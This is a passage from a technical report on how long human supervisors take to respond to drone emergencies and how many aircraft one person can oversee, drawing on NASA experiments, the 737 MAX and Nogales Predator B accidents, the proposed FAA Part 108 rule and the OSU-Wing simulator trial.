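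Even for alarms, a full takeover takes longer than 15 seconds. NASA (2016) divides the response to a traffic alert into stages that include notifying air traffic control, getting approval, starting to enter a command, sending the first version, sending the final version and completing the manoeuvre. Monk and colleagues measured only up to the first command, so their figures leave out the time needed to correct a wrong command and the time the drone takes to move.

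### Understanding the problem and choosing a response

In *An Evaluation of Detect and Avoid (DAA) Displays for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Fern, Rorie and colleagues divide the pilot's work into detecting a threat, choosing a manoeuvre and carrying it out. Their 12 pilots responded faster with displays that gave more information about conflicts and possible solutions. Fern and colleagues also expected pilots to be faster when traffic appeared on the main map instead of a separate screen, but found no significant difference.

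Mueller and colleagues compared four displays, each used by 16 pilots. The basic one showed nearby aircraft and sounded alerts. Two others added coloured bands marking the headings and altitudes to avoid. Pilots were responsible for coming too close to another aircraft in just under 20 per cent of encounters when using the basic display, and in about 5 per cent when using the bands. On the fourth display, pilots had to rotate an arrow to test each heading, which took three to five seconds longer on average than reading the bands.

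Even when the first alert gave pilots ample time, coming 70 to 80 seconds ahead, those with the basic display still came too close in 9 of 36 encounters. Satisfying the inequality gives the supervisor a chance to act but doesn't ensure that the action is correct.

The traffic experiments are weak evidence of how long it takes to understand an unfamiliar failure, because the alert named the problem and the map showed where it was. Research on people who are "out of the loop", meaning they have been watching automation and have lost track of what it is doing, is more relevant. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* cites 1995 work by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris on the loss of awareness and manual skill that makes taking over difficult. In their experiment, an expert system helped people with a navigation task and then failed. Those with poorer situation awareness took longer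 to decide after the failure. Endsley and Kiris thought the main cause was the change from doing the task to passively watching it, and people who kept more control lost less awareness.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), a later experiment with 30 people, found that recovering from a failure was harder when the automation had been carrying out the task, which fits the lumberjack effect. These laboratory results suggest that drone supervisors will be slow to take over, but they don't show how many seconds the delay will last.

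Taking over is harder when the supervisor has to switch between aircraft. Xu and colleagues note that many control stations spread information over camera feeds, panels of flight data and flat maps, which the supervisor has to combine mentally. The supervisor may also have to mentally rotate a view to work out which way the aircraft is pointing. Xu and colleagues allowed five seconds for understanding the situation, which may be enough for a familiar problem but seems short for one the supervisor has never seen.

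Automated cars pose a similar problem when they hand control back to the driver. But the driver has only one car to attend to, can feel it brake and can look up at the road. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remotely operated cars, notes that remote operators can't feel the car's motion or hear its surroundings, and have to cope with signal delays. Someone supervising a fleet remotely is therefore likely to need longer to respond than the times measured in cars suggest.

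### Why the average response is misleading

A supervisor who responds in 15 seconds on average will sometimes take 30. Mueller and colleagues found that their response-time data best fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed curve with most values fairly close together and a long tail of slow ones. The risk of losing an aircraft depends on how much of that tail exceeds the time the emergency allows.

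Suppose a supervisor has 25 seconds to respond. With one display, supervisors take 15 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 5 seconds. With another, they take 13 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 9 seconds. If both sets of times follow a gamma distribution, supervisors miss the deadline about 4 per cent of the time with the first display and 10 per cent with the second, even though they respond faster on average with the second.

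Something like this may have happened with the rotating arrow. Pilots responded faster on average with it than with the basic display, but it also had two failures due to slow responses, more than any other display. Two cases are too few to establish a difference, but Mueller and colleagues suggest that pilots sometimes spent too long searching for a good heading. They also describe pilots who watched a conflict develop for too long or repeatedly tried to reach a controller on a busy frequency.

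The times for the second drone in danger also varied widely around the 30-second average. The standard error that Monk and colleagues report implies a standard deviation of about 9 seconds among the 15 pilots. If the times were roughly normally distributed, about one pilot in six took longer than 39 seconds.

Long delays also tend to occur together. A storm can lengthen the queue and make each aircraft's problem harder to understand, so a supervisor who reaches an aircraft late may also need longer to deal with it. A company that measures each delay separately on quiet days and adds up the averages will underestimate how often the total is too long.

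### From five seconds to several minutes

The time available to respond varies far more between emergencies than response times vary between supervisors. The traffic-alert thresholds in the table are NASA's, and the other rows are calculated from the stated assumptions.

| Emergency | Assumptions | Time budget | Does the ratio matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss of power | Fall from 122 m (400 ft) without air resistance | 5 s | No, too fast for anyone |
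| Head-on encounter, detected late | 1.5 km away, closing at 90 m/s | 17 s | No, too fast for anyone |
| Head-on encounter, detected earlier | 3 km away, closing at 90 m/s | 33 s | Yes |
| Loss of navigation near a crane | 200 m away, drifting at 5 m/s | 40 s | Yes |
| Traffic alert for a large drone | NASA's red and yellow thresholds | 25 to 75 s | Yes, if several need help |
| Battery draining too fast | 10 minutes of power left, base 6 minutes away | 4 min | Very little |
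| Approaching gust front | 5 km away, moving at 15 m/s | 5.5 min | Yes, if it affects many aircraft |

Without air resistance, a fall from height *h* takes √(2*h*/*g*) seconds, where *g* is gravitational acceleration, 9.81 metres per second squared. A drone would therefore fall 122 metres in 5.0 seconds. If air resistance limited its speed to 25 metres per second, the fall would still take less than 7 seconds. Pilots in the NASA experiment needed about 10 seconds to respond to a red alert, so a supervisor would be too slow to help whether they had one drone or 50. Only an automatic device, such as a parachute that opens by itself, can help. Many designers already leave urgent actions to automation. *GURU* (2026), a design for automating aerospace work, leaves time-critical movement to the aircraft and makes the human responsible for the mission's goals, limits and exceptions.

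People can sometimes respond in a very short time if they have already noticed the problem. In the experiment by Mueller and colleagues, pilots had less than 10 seconds' warning in 60 encounters and still kept the aircraft apart in 24 of them. They had often noticed the other aircraft and were ready to act when the alert sounded. But each pilot was flying a single drone, and someone supervising 50 is unlikely to be watching the right one before an alert sounds.

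Battery problems allow more delay because the supervisor's options run out one at a time. A drone with 10 minutes of power that is 6 minutes from base can still get home if the supervisor acts within 4 minutes. If an open field is 1 minute away, the supervisor has 9 minutes to choose to land there instead. After a 5-minute delay, the company would have to go and collect the drone, but the drone need not crash. The ratio of drones to supervisors could be very high before 5-minute waits became common, as long as an alarm reported the problem promptly.

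Weather usually gives enough warning to land one aircraft, but not necessarily a fleet. The gust front in the table arrives in about 330 seconds. If each drone needs two minutes to land, the supervisor has 210 seconds to send the commands, which is enough for 14 drones at 15 seconds each. A supervisor of ten drones would finish with a minute to spare, but a supervisor of 50 would still have 36 in the air when the front arrived, unless a single command could land them all.

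### A head-on encounter at two workloads

In the 33-second encounter, a drone's sensor first detects a light aircraft 3 kilometres away. The two aircraft are already too close by the standard Mueller and colleagues used for large drones. Suppose the software raises an alarm but waits for the supervisor to approve a descent. Once approved, the command takes one second to reach the drone, which then takes six seconds to descend 30 metres.

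The response times come from Monk and colleagues, who give 15 seconds for a drone that isn't on the main display and another 15 if the supervisor is dealing with a different conflict.

| | Supervisor free | Supervisor busy |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for attention | 0 s | 15 s |
| Notice, understand, decide and send | 15 s | 15 s |
| Command arrives and drone moves clear | 7 s | 7 s |
| **Takeover time** | **22 s** | **37 s** |
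| **Margin before impact** | **11 s** | **4 s too late** |

The same person, with the same skill and screen, saves the drone in one case and loses it in the other. In practice, even the free supervisor will sometimes respond too late. If response times follow a gamma distribution with a mean of 15 seconds and a standard deviation of 7.5 seconds, this will happen in roughly one encounter in 12.

How often the supervisor is busy depends on the ratio. The drone can afford a wait of 11 seconds. In the queueing model described earlier, with tasks that take 14 seconds on average, the chance of a longer wait is

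ρ × e^(−11(1 − ρ)/14)

where ρ is the share of time that the supervisor is busy. At 40 per cent, the drone waits too long in 25 per cent of encounters. At 70 per cent, it waits too long in 55 per cent. For the radio calls of simulated air taxis, those workloads correspond to about six and ten aircraft. Putting urgent alarms at the front of the queue reduces the figures to 18 and 32 per cent.

A better sensor can help as much as assigning fewer aircraft to each supervisor. Detecting the other aircraft at 4 kilometres instead of 3 adds 11 seconds to the time available. If the supervisor handles urgent alarms first and is busy 70 per cent of the time, the drone would then wait too long in about 15 per cent of encounters. That is slightly fewer than if the company kept the old sensor and cut the supervisor's workload to 40 per cent. If the sensor detects the other aircraft only at 1.5 kilometres,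 the time available is 17 seconds, but even a free supervisor needs 22.

Letting the drone descend without approval removes the supervisor's delay. About 70 per cent of the pilots in the experiment by Monk and colleagues said they would be comfortable with automatic avoidance when a threat needed immediate action. With automatic avoidance, the supervisor matters only if the manoeuvre fails, and much of the 33 seconds has gone by the time that becomes apparent.

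### Four seconds in the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's safety assessment of its 737 MAX airliner relied on a takeover time that one of the company's own test pilots had already failed to meet. A flight-control function called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too steeply into the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could activate it repeatedly. This happened on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

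Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation as a familiar failure, in which the motor that adjusts the tail keeps running when it shouldn't, and respond within four seconds. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes simulator tests from 2012. One Boeing pilot, helped by good teamwork, responded in about four seconds. Another took more than 10 seconds and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the committee found no sign that anyone had told the FAA.

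The assumption affected the aircraft's design. Manufacturers classify possible failures by the severity of their consequences, and more severe classifications require stronger safeguards. According to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*, the assumed four-second response was one reason for classifying this failure as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The House committee notes that Boeing's classification did not require MCAS to use more than one sensor. A second sensor would have made a fast human response less important.

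Boeing's tests also made the failure easier to recognise than it was in flight. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that Boeing moved the tail surface directly in the simulator and did not simulate a faulty sensor. On the real flights, the faulty sensor also set off the stall warning that shakes the captain's control column, along with alerts about conflicting airspeed and altitude readings. The crews had to work out which of several problems to deal with first.

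The crews' responses varied widely. On the flight before Lion Air flight 610 crashed, a different crew in the same aircraft corrected several nose-down movements before the captain switched off the electric motor. When he switched it back on, the problem returned, so he switched it off again and landed safely. The crew of flight 610 countered more than 20 movements in six minutes, but did not fully counter the last few. On the Ethiopian flight, the captain began adjusting the tail to counter the first movement about 12 seconds after it started.

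The Lion Air crew's response shows why takeover time has to be measured up to an effective action. The crew made many corrections, but each one countered a single movement and did not stop MCAS from making another. A test that measured only the time to the first correction would have recorded a successful response. The same could happen with a drone supervisor who quickly tells an aircraft to hold its position when its estimate of that position is wrong.

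The comparison with drone supervision has limits. Each airliner had two pilots responsible for only that aircraft, and the accident crews were under far more physical and emotional strain than someone at a desk. Boeing had also told pilots very little about MCAS, whereas a drone company can train its supervisors on every automatic function. But a supervisor with many aircraft may have to work through several conflicting alerts on one before attending to the others.

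A panel of aviation authorities that reviewed the certification found no studies to support the FAA's guidance on pilots' reaction times. The NTSB recommended that the FAA develop methods to check such assumptions, and that manufacturers consider every alert a crew might face at once. A drone company whose safety case assumes a 15-second response needs the same kind of evidence, including data on how often its supervisors take much longer.

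Boeing also changed the aircraft. Shepardson (2019) reports that the revised software compares both sensors and keeps MCAS from operating if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. MCAS can also activate only once unless the problem has been completely resolved. These changes make the emergency less likely and give pilots more time to deal with it, so their safety no longer depends on responding within four seconds.

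## What the supervisor can still do: commands, data links and skill

Even a supervisor who reacts in time can only send the commands that the control system offers, and most of those commands rely on parts of the aircraft that may be failing. Wing's supervisors have no joystick, while Flytrex trains its supervisors to take over an aircraft, so a Flytrex supervisor might be able to remedy a fault that a Wing supervisor could not.

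### Which command fixes which failure

| Command | Problems it can solve | When it doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Pause launches | Approaching storm, faulty software update | The aircraft is already in the air |
| Change the route | Closed airspace, local bad weather | The aircraft's position estimate is wrong |
| Change altitude | Nearby traffic | The aircraft has lost power |
| Hold position | Blocked delivery site | The battery is low or the position estimate is wrong |
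| Return to base | Worsening weather, battery drain noticed early | There isn't enough power to get back |
| Land now | Nearly empty battery | There are people, water or traffic below |
| Stop the motors | Drone out of control over empty ground | There is anyone underneath |
| Fly by hand | Faulty navigation or route software | The link is slow, there is no camera view or the supervisor is out of practice |

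"Return to base" takes one click because the software works out the route, the speed and the landing. If that software is at fault, the supervisor needs a command that bypasses it, such as flying by hand or stopping the motors. Mistakes with these commands also do the most damage.

Some commands leave less time for others. Holding position is tempting for a busy supervisor because it postpones a decision, but it drains the battery power the drone needs to return to base.

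Flying by hand also requires a fast data link. If the supervisor's correction arrives half a second after an event in front of the drone's camera, a drone flying at 20 metres per second has already travelled 10 metres. That could be fatal beside a crane, but the same delay hardly affects an order to return to base.

While the supervisor flies one aircraft manually, the others go unwatched. The risk is usually small. If each aircraft has one anomaly per 1,000 flight hours, the chance that at least one of 49 others will have one during three minutes of manual flying is about 1 in 400. That chance is much higher if the first aircraft's problem came from a storm or a software update that affects them all.

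### After the link drops

Every command in the table except pausing launches has to reach the aircraft by radio. When the data link fails, the aircraft follows a lost-link plan loaded beforehand, which might be to wait for the link to return, fly home or land. The proposed Part 108 rule would require operators to have lost-link procedures and ensure reliable communications, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

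The NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) describes one such plan for a Predator B, a five-ton surveillance aircraft that US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) flew along the Mexican border. If the aircraft lost the link, it would normally turn to a preset heading, climb at full power for 51 seconds, fly to a point 2.5 nautical miles away and follow a fixed path until the link returned. It could not land by itself, so if the link never returned, it would run out of fuel and crash somewhere along the path.

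A contractor had chosen the points on that path using a website's satellite images, some of them one to three years old. Neither the contractor nor CBP did any other check that the points avoided populated areas. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2007), the NTSB added that pilots didn't know where the aircraft would go first after losing the link. One pilot entered a lost-link altitude at the start of a mission and didn't raise it when the aircraft moved to an area that required a higher one.

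A supervisor can do nothing for an aircraft while its link is lost, whether they supervise one aircraft or 50. Human control then depends on the people who wrote the plan the aircraft follows and on whether anyone has kept it up to date. If a person needed 10 seconds to check each aircraft's plan every five minutes, 10 aircraft would take up a third of the supervisor's time. Fifty would need 500 seconds of checking every 300 seconds, so software would have to do it.

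Many aircraft can also lose their links at the same time, for example if they all use the same mobile network. If ten drones then fly home at once and each takes 30 seconds to land, the last needs enough battery power to wait four and a half minutes. The supervisor can't change the landing order, but can still pause launches, clear the landing area and warn other airspace users.

### A closed fuel valve near Nogales

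On April 25, 2006, a Predator B crashed near Nogales, Arizona, after its pilot, who had no other aircraft to watch, accidentally cut off the engine's fuel. The aircraft came down within 100 yards of a house, but nobody was hurt.

The ground station had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot normally flew from one while a Border Patrol agent operated the camera from the other. Each console had a lever whose function depended on which console was flying the aircraft. On the flying console, the lever's forward position let fuel through and its middle position shut it off. On the camera console, the lever controlled the camera's iris and usually sat in the middle.

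That night the pilot's console froze, and he decided to fly from the camera console instead. The checklist required him to match the levers first, but he later told investigators that he was in a hurry and didn't use it. Control moved to the camera console at 3:32:57 a.m. with its lever still in the middle, which closed the fuel valve.

An engine warning appeared four seconds later, on a display that did not rank warnings by urgency. The alarm used the same tone for every fault, and a technician who heard it thought the aircraft had lost its satellite connection. The pilot could see that the aircraft was losing height but didn't know why, and he thought the second console might have frozen too. He and the technician shut down the ground transmitter so the aircraft would start its lost-link plan.

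That plan began with a climb, which was impossible without an engine. By 3:35:03, about two minutes after the warning, the station had lost all data from the aircraft. The aircraft glided for about another 15 minutes, dropping too low for the ground station's radio to reach it. The instructor, who arrived soon after the transmitter shut down, saw at once that the controls were in the wrong positions but could not regain contact.

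The Nogales pilot met three of the four conditions for meaningful oversight. He noticed the problem, had a working command, and had time to use it. The NTSB concluded that he should have been able to restart the engine if he had quickly diagnosed the failure. In 2004 a Coast Guard crew had shut down the engine of a very similar aircraft in the same way and restarted it. But the Nogales pilot didn't understand what had gone wrong, so he chose a command that would have suited a frozen console but made the real problem worse.

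When the engine stopped, the aircraft switched off its satellite link to save battery power. That link could have carried basic autopilot commands after the main link was lost. The automatic ignition also needed the satellite system, so the engine could not restart automatically. A safety case that treated the engine, the backup link and the automatic restart as independent would have been badly wrong.

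Problems with equipment, training and supervision preceded the pilot's mistake. CBP's log listed 16 console freezes since December 12, 2005, two of them just before this flight took off, and staff had come to treat them as routine. The pilot had flown 519 hours on the Predator A, which has no such lever, and only 27 on the Predator B. His training records showed no specific practice in switching consoles. CBP had allowed him to fly only with an instructor in the ground station, but the instructor was in another building and the pilot had to phone him.

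Air traffic controllers also wrongly expected the aircraft to follow its usual lost-link course at 15,000 feet. The pilot didn't tell them that it had descended below its assigned airspace, though he could have done so without any link to the aircraft.

The accident shows that a 1:1 ratio doesn't guarantee effective control, though a person with ten aircraft would have had even less time to work out the fault. The NTSB thought that an emergency could quickly overload a single pilot and recommended keeping a backup pilot readily available. Having more people in the room was not enough. CBP's procedures already called for the technician to help with the checklist as a co-pilot, but that didn't happen.

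### Simplified controls under Part 108

Part 108 would prevent a mistake like the pilot's by removing the lever. DroneXL (2025) quotes the FAA's explanation of the simplified user interaction requirement, which would rule out designs that have the flight coordinator fly with a stick, yoke, throttle or joystick. Buttons, knobs and touchscreens would be acceptable only for "simple commands such as changes in air speed, altitude, and heading". Sugahara, a speaker in Autonomy Global's *Drone Policy Update*, warns that drones with manual control would not be eligible, so many operators would have to buy new ones.

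The FAA reasons that the industry already relies more on technology than on human intervention to keep flights safe. Under its proposal, a flight coordinator would be necessary only if the manufacturer's operating instructions called for one, and the manufacturer would also determine whether one coordinator could supervise several aircraft. With FAA approval, an aircraft could fly with nobody watching it.

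Many operators objected to the proposed rule. DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025) reports that commenters saw human intervention as a safety backstop that the rule would eliminate, and said the rule would ground existing operations that depend on skilled pilots. They have a point about software faults, because a supervisor who can act only through the autopilot has no remedy if the autopilot fails.

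Simple commands can still help a drone whose satellite position is wrong. The drone drifting towards a crane can hold a heading with a compass and an altitude with a pressure sensor. If its software allows this without a reliable satellite position, an order to climb could take it over the crane without anyone flying it by hand.

The Nogales accident supports both sides. Without a fuel lever, the pilot could not have shut off the fuel by leaving the lever in the wrong position. But once the valve had closed, a pilot whose screen offered only speed, altitude and heading could not have reopened it. Removing low-level controls is safer only if the software takes over the emergency tasks people used them for. The NTSB accordingly recommended giving the Predator a way to restart its engine without the line-of-sight link, such as an automatic restart.

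Whether manual control would make a fleet safer depends on how often supervisors take over unnecessarily and how often they crash when they do. Suppose that in a million flights the software fails dangerously ten times, and that a supervisor flying by hand could save three of those aircraft, but supervisors also take over on 100 flights that the software would have completed safely. Manual control then saves two aircraft overall if they crash 1 per cent of those 100 flights, and loses two if they crash 5 per cent. The break-even rate is 3 per cent, and a supervisor who seldom flies by hand could easily crash more often than that.

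A counter-proposal in DroneXL (2025) would keep most of Part 108 and add a separate category for low-risk flights, in which a certificated pilot flies by hand or uses a simple preset route. This would preserve the work of people who inspect a roof or map a field with one drone. It would not require someone supervising 50 delivery aircraft to be able to fly any of them.

### Which skills fade

FLYING reports that pilots also objected to the proposal's relaxed training requirements. Even a well-trained supervisor may forget how to handle a failure that almost never happens, though some skills last longer than others.

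In a 2014 study, Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that the automation normally handled, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

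A supervisor who has never flown the aircraft by hand lacks hand-flying skill, but on this evidence that is less worrying than gaps in the other skills the job needs. Supervisors still have to diagnose faults, keep track of where an aircraft is when the map may be wrong, and know which commands depend on which sensors. These resemble the skills that the airline pilots lost, and a supervisor gets little practice in them on a normal shift. The pilots had at least learned them thoroughly when they trained to fly without automation, whereas a supervisor who has only worked with automation may never have done so.

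The Nogales accident is more direct evidence about remote pilots, but it concerns skills the pilot had hardly practised rather than skills that had faded. The NTSB found that he was not proficient in emergency procedures. His training syllabus mentioned them, but his records didn't specify which ones he had practised. His long experience on the Predator A may have misled him, since it had given him no reason to think about that lever. Drone supervisors could have the same difficulty when a company adds a new model or an update changes what a familiar button does.

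### Practising for rare faults

Part 108 would require flight coordinators to have at least five hours of operating experience in the previous 12 months on the particular make and model, according to DroneXL. The Nogales pilot would have met that standard, because he had flown all 27 of his Predator B hours in the 90 days before the accident, five of them on training flights.

A supervisor would learn very little about failures from five hours of normal operations. If one anomaly occurred per 1,000 flight hours, the chance of encountering one in that time would be 5 per cent with ten aircraft and 22 per cent with 50. The proposal separately requires operators to train their staff, so how well supervisors are prepared for failures depends largely on whether that training includes realistic emergencies.

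Higher ratios give supervisors more practice with anomalies. At the same rate, if there are ten equally common kinds, a supervisor of ten aircraft sees each kind about twice a year and a supervisor of 50 sees it nine times. But the software resolves most anomalies without help, so supervisors may carry out very few of the recoveries they watch.

A simulator can supply the missing practice quickly. In NASA's experiment with military drone pilots, each 40-minute mission included six traffic conflicts. Three such sessions would present 18 problems, about as many as a supervisor of ten aircraft encounters in a year. Supervisors can also practise choices too dangerous to try over a real suburb, such as landing a drone whose position estimate is wrong. No Predator B simulator was available before the Nogales accident, so the pilot did all flight training on the real aircraft.

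We know less about how often supervisors need this practice. Casner and colleagues compared kinds of skill, not training intervals, and airline pilots may forget at a different rate from people who have never flown. A company could find out by giving some supervisors an unannounced simulated failure one month after training, others after three months and others after six. If the share who choose a useful command in time falls sharply between three and six months, six months is too long. The test should also include as many aircraft as the supervisor normally oversees, because someone who can diagnose a fault with one aircraft on the screen may fail with 50.

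The simulator has to reproduce the confusion as well as the fault, and Boeing's tests of MCAS left out the confusion. An exercise based on the Nogales crash that began with a clear "fuel valve closed" message would teach a supervisor to move a lever, but not how to work out that it needed moving, which was the pilot's difficulty.

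## What trials and operations at high ratios have shown

*OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) describes the best public evidence that high ratios work. In a simulator, six Wing supervisors each oversaw dozens of drones, with as many as 96 in the air, and their workload barely changed. Much of the other evidence so far suggests that one person would struggle to supervise dozens of drones.

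The six participants already supervised drones for a living, and the simulator used Wing's delivery screen. Each completed two one-hour trials in one day. The first had about 30 drones in the air, flying from 10 or 24 launch sites around Dallas-Fort Worth. The second used 24 sites and averaged 76 drones. Quiet periods alternated with three events: a crewed aircraft flying near the drones, then two such aircraft, and finally bad weather. Sensors recorded heart rate, breathing, eye movements, speech and muscle activity. Software converted the readings into a workload score from 0 to 100, where 60 or more counts as overload.

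| Average per supervisor | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Drones in the air | 29 | 76 |
| Workload from sensors | 29 | 29 |
| Workload by own rating | 22 | 18 |
| Correct answers about the situation | 93% | 96% |
| Interactions with screens and manuals | 263 | 206 |
| Time looking at Wing's delivery screen, per drone | 24 s | 8 s |

Adams and colleagues conclude that the results "debunk" the theory that more aircraft harm a supervisor's performance.

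Workload likely stayed flat because Wing's drones make their deliveries without help, so the supervisors mostly looked for things that could affect the whole area. They spent about half of each hour looking at a map of crewed aircraft and about two minutes looking at the weather report. A helicopter crossing Dallas is one aircraft to watch whether it passes 30 drones or 96, and a single command pauses launches for the entire fleet. If the job consists only of such tasks, adding drones should hardly make it harder. The participants were also professionals doing a realistic version of their own work, so this is stronger evidence about Wing than the static mock-ups behind NASA's warning about going from four vehicles to ten.

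As the last row of the table shows, supervisors spent slightly less time on the delivery screen in the second trial, although it showed more than twice as many drones. That does no harm unless an individual drone needs attention, and none did because the trials included no drone failures. Wing's supervisors can take essentially two actions, pausing launches and ordering drones to land immediately. Adams and colleagues left out the landing command, which supervisors very rarely use, to concentrate on monitoring and the first response. The experiment therefore tested whether a person can monitor an area with many drones, but did not test whether they can save an individual drone.

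### A change in the weather

The supervisors only had to act when bad weather required a pause, since the researchers planned the encounters with crewed aircraft so that none would require one. About 52 minutes into each trial, an experimenter updated the airport weather report, a line of coded text in a corner of one screen. In the first trial, the wind rose from 12 to 22 knots, so "16012KT" became "17022KT". The supervisors should then have paused operations for the rest of the session.

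The supervisors later answered two questions about whether they expected the system's status to change in the next few minutes. An answer was correct only if the supervisor had already paused and answered no. In the first trial, four of the six got the first question wrong, more than two minutes after the weather changed. Three also got the second wrong, more than five minutes after the change. Adams and colleagues attribute the errors to supervisors not noticing the change or not reacting to it. The answers don't show which, so it's unclear whether the supervisors needed an alert about the new wind speed or a clearer rule for responding to it.

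A delay like this matters more with a larger fleet, even if the supervisor reacts just as fast. Suppose each flight lasts 20 minutes and the supervisor pauses launches 5 minutes 40 seconds late. During the delay, about 8 more drones take off into bad weather if an average of 29 are in the air, and about 22 more if the average is 76.

The overall score of 93 per cent does not reflect most of this, because most of the 18 questions each supervisor answered per trial were easy to get right. During the quiet periods, any aircraft on the map was accepted as the one behaving most erratically, and "no" was the correct answer to both questions about upcoming changes. Someone who always named an aircraft at random, always answered no and never paused would have scored at least 14 out of 18, or 78 per cent. After the weather turned in the first trial, 7 of the supervisors' 12 answers about upcoming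 changes were wrong.

They did much better in the second, busier trial, where the published percentages imply that only 2 of the 12 were wrong. Adams and colleagues attribute this to learning, which is plausible because the supervisors had met a weather change at the same point a few hours earlier. However, the second change was low cloud instead of strong wind, and may have been easier or harder to spot. The improvement shows that a person supervising 76 drones can notice a weather change they have reason to expect, but it is much weaker evidence that they would notice an unexpected one.

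Even in the first trial, the change was not a complete surprise, because the experimenters had told all but the first two participants that the weather report would update at 45 minutes past the hour, give or take ten minutes. At least two of the four who got the first question wrong therefore knew roughly when to look. But the weather display was a stand-in, because the researchers couldn't alter the live tools that Wing normally uses. Supervisors might do better with those tools, and an alarm for wind above the limit would be easy to add. The result suggests that supervisors can miss changes that don't set off an alarm, as the vigilance experiments would lead one to expect.

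### Six people, always in the same order

With only six participants, the experiment could easily miss a problem that affects a minority of supervisors. Even if all six had handled everything perfectly, we could say with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than 39 per cent of similar supervisors would fail. The observed weather error rate, four out of six, is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 22 to 96 per cent.

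Adams and colleagues calculated that six people gave them an 89 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. That chance is reasonable for workload, which they measured continuously, but it doesn't apply to rare mistakes. The one effect of fleet size they found was that workload rose slightly more with the larger fleet when two crewed aircraft were nearby, though it stayed far below overload. One supervisor failed to identify an intruding aircraft in both trials.

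The fixed order is a more serious problem. Everyone supervised the smaller fleet first, and many said their workload felt higher at the start because they didn't know what to expect. Practice could have made the second trial easier while the extra drones made it harder, leaving workload unchanged. Having half the supervisors start with the larger fleet would have separated these effects. The size of the larger fleet also varied for reasons the researchers couldn't find, averaging about 90 drones in the first week of testing and 62 in the second.

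Wing supplied the supervisors, the simulator and the training facility, and its staff triggered the simulated encounters. NASA funded the study, according to Oregon State University's *Aiming for Safer Skies through UAS research*. Wing has an obvious interest in the result, but an outside team would have had great difficulty running a realistic trial without the company, and the researchers published the weather errors with their other results. Their choice of conditions matters more than Wing's involvement. They describe this as a baseline study of factors they expected to have little effect, so "debunk" is too strong a word for what they found.

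The team planned a second phase to vary factors they did expect to matter, such as the size of the area and the density of drones in it. Oregon State's October 2025 account doesn't mention this phase, and the team had apparently published no results from it by early December 2026.

The same team has found difficulties with only four aircraft. In Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response*, certified pilots supervised four large simulated aircraft fighting a wildfire. They had to send commands to individual aircraft, answer a coordinator by radio and keep clear of other traffic. The pilots coped overall, but their performance worsened when other aircraft intruded, especially when two arrived at once from distant places. The two experiments support the NASA-sponsored working group's view that the number of aircraft alone is a poor measure of difficulty.

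### A logarithmic model of workload

Adams and colleagues also estimated the supervisors' workload with a computer model, based on this formula:

w = a(1 + r ln n)

Here w is the workload of supervising n drones, a is the workload of supervising one, and ln is the natural logarithm. The parameter r, set here to 0.5, controls how quickly workload grows. Thirty drones then create 2.7 times the workload of one, and 90 create 3.25 times, so tripling the fleet adds only 20 per cent. In the standard version of the modelling software, each new drone adds the same amount, so 90 drones would create three times the workload of 30.

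The logarithm comes from Adams and colleagues' assumption that people scan a large group efficiently, so search time grows more slowly than the number of drones. They also assume that workload rises in line with search time. If checking one drone takes three seconds, the formula gives just under 10 seconds for checking 90, or about a tenth of a second each. That is believable if the supervisor glances at a map on which a stray drone stands out, but not if the supervisor has to read each drone's battery level and compare it with the distance left to fly, which would take 90 times as long for 90 drones as for one.

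The model did not fit the results well, even though Adams and colleagues set it to the average number of drones in the air during the trials. It gave average workloads of 78 for the smaller fleet and 92 for the larger one, both well into overload, while the sensors gave about 29 for each. The model therefore predicted an 18 per cent rise in workload from the smaller fleet to the larger one, but the sensors showed almost none. Adams and colleagues blame the limits of the modelling software and the lack of accurate models for this kind of work.

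Another possible reason is that the model and the sensors measured different things. The model estimated the effort needed to monitor every drone and deal with every event, while the sensors recorded the effort people made. Someone who skips the weather report or looks at each drone for 8 seconds an hour has a low workload. A normal reading shows that a supervisor isn't overwhelmed, but not whether they are doing everything the job requires.

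### One commander and a hundred robots

Adams and colleagues based their value of r on two earlier projects that Julie Adams worked on. One was part of OFFSET, a programme run by the US military's research agency, DARPA, to develop robot swarms for use in cities. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) answers the question in its title with "Yes!"

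In November 2021, at an army training site in Kentucky, one person at a time commanded a swarm of small drones and ground vehicles. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and could not see the real robots. Most orders, such as to survey the outside of a building, went to groups of robots, and software could choose which robots to send and plan their routes. The robots searched for markers representing hostile fighters, explosives and other objects. On one day the commander deployed 103 different vehicles during a two-hour shift, but some were simulated and they were not all moving at once.

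Sensors produced 12,181 usable estimates of the commanders' workload, one every five seconds, covering about 17 hours in total. Only 377 of them, about 3 per cent or half an hour, were in the overload range. The longest continuous stretch of overload lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds. It came when the communications network kept failing, so the commander was struggling to get orders through to a mostly idle swarm.

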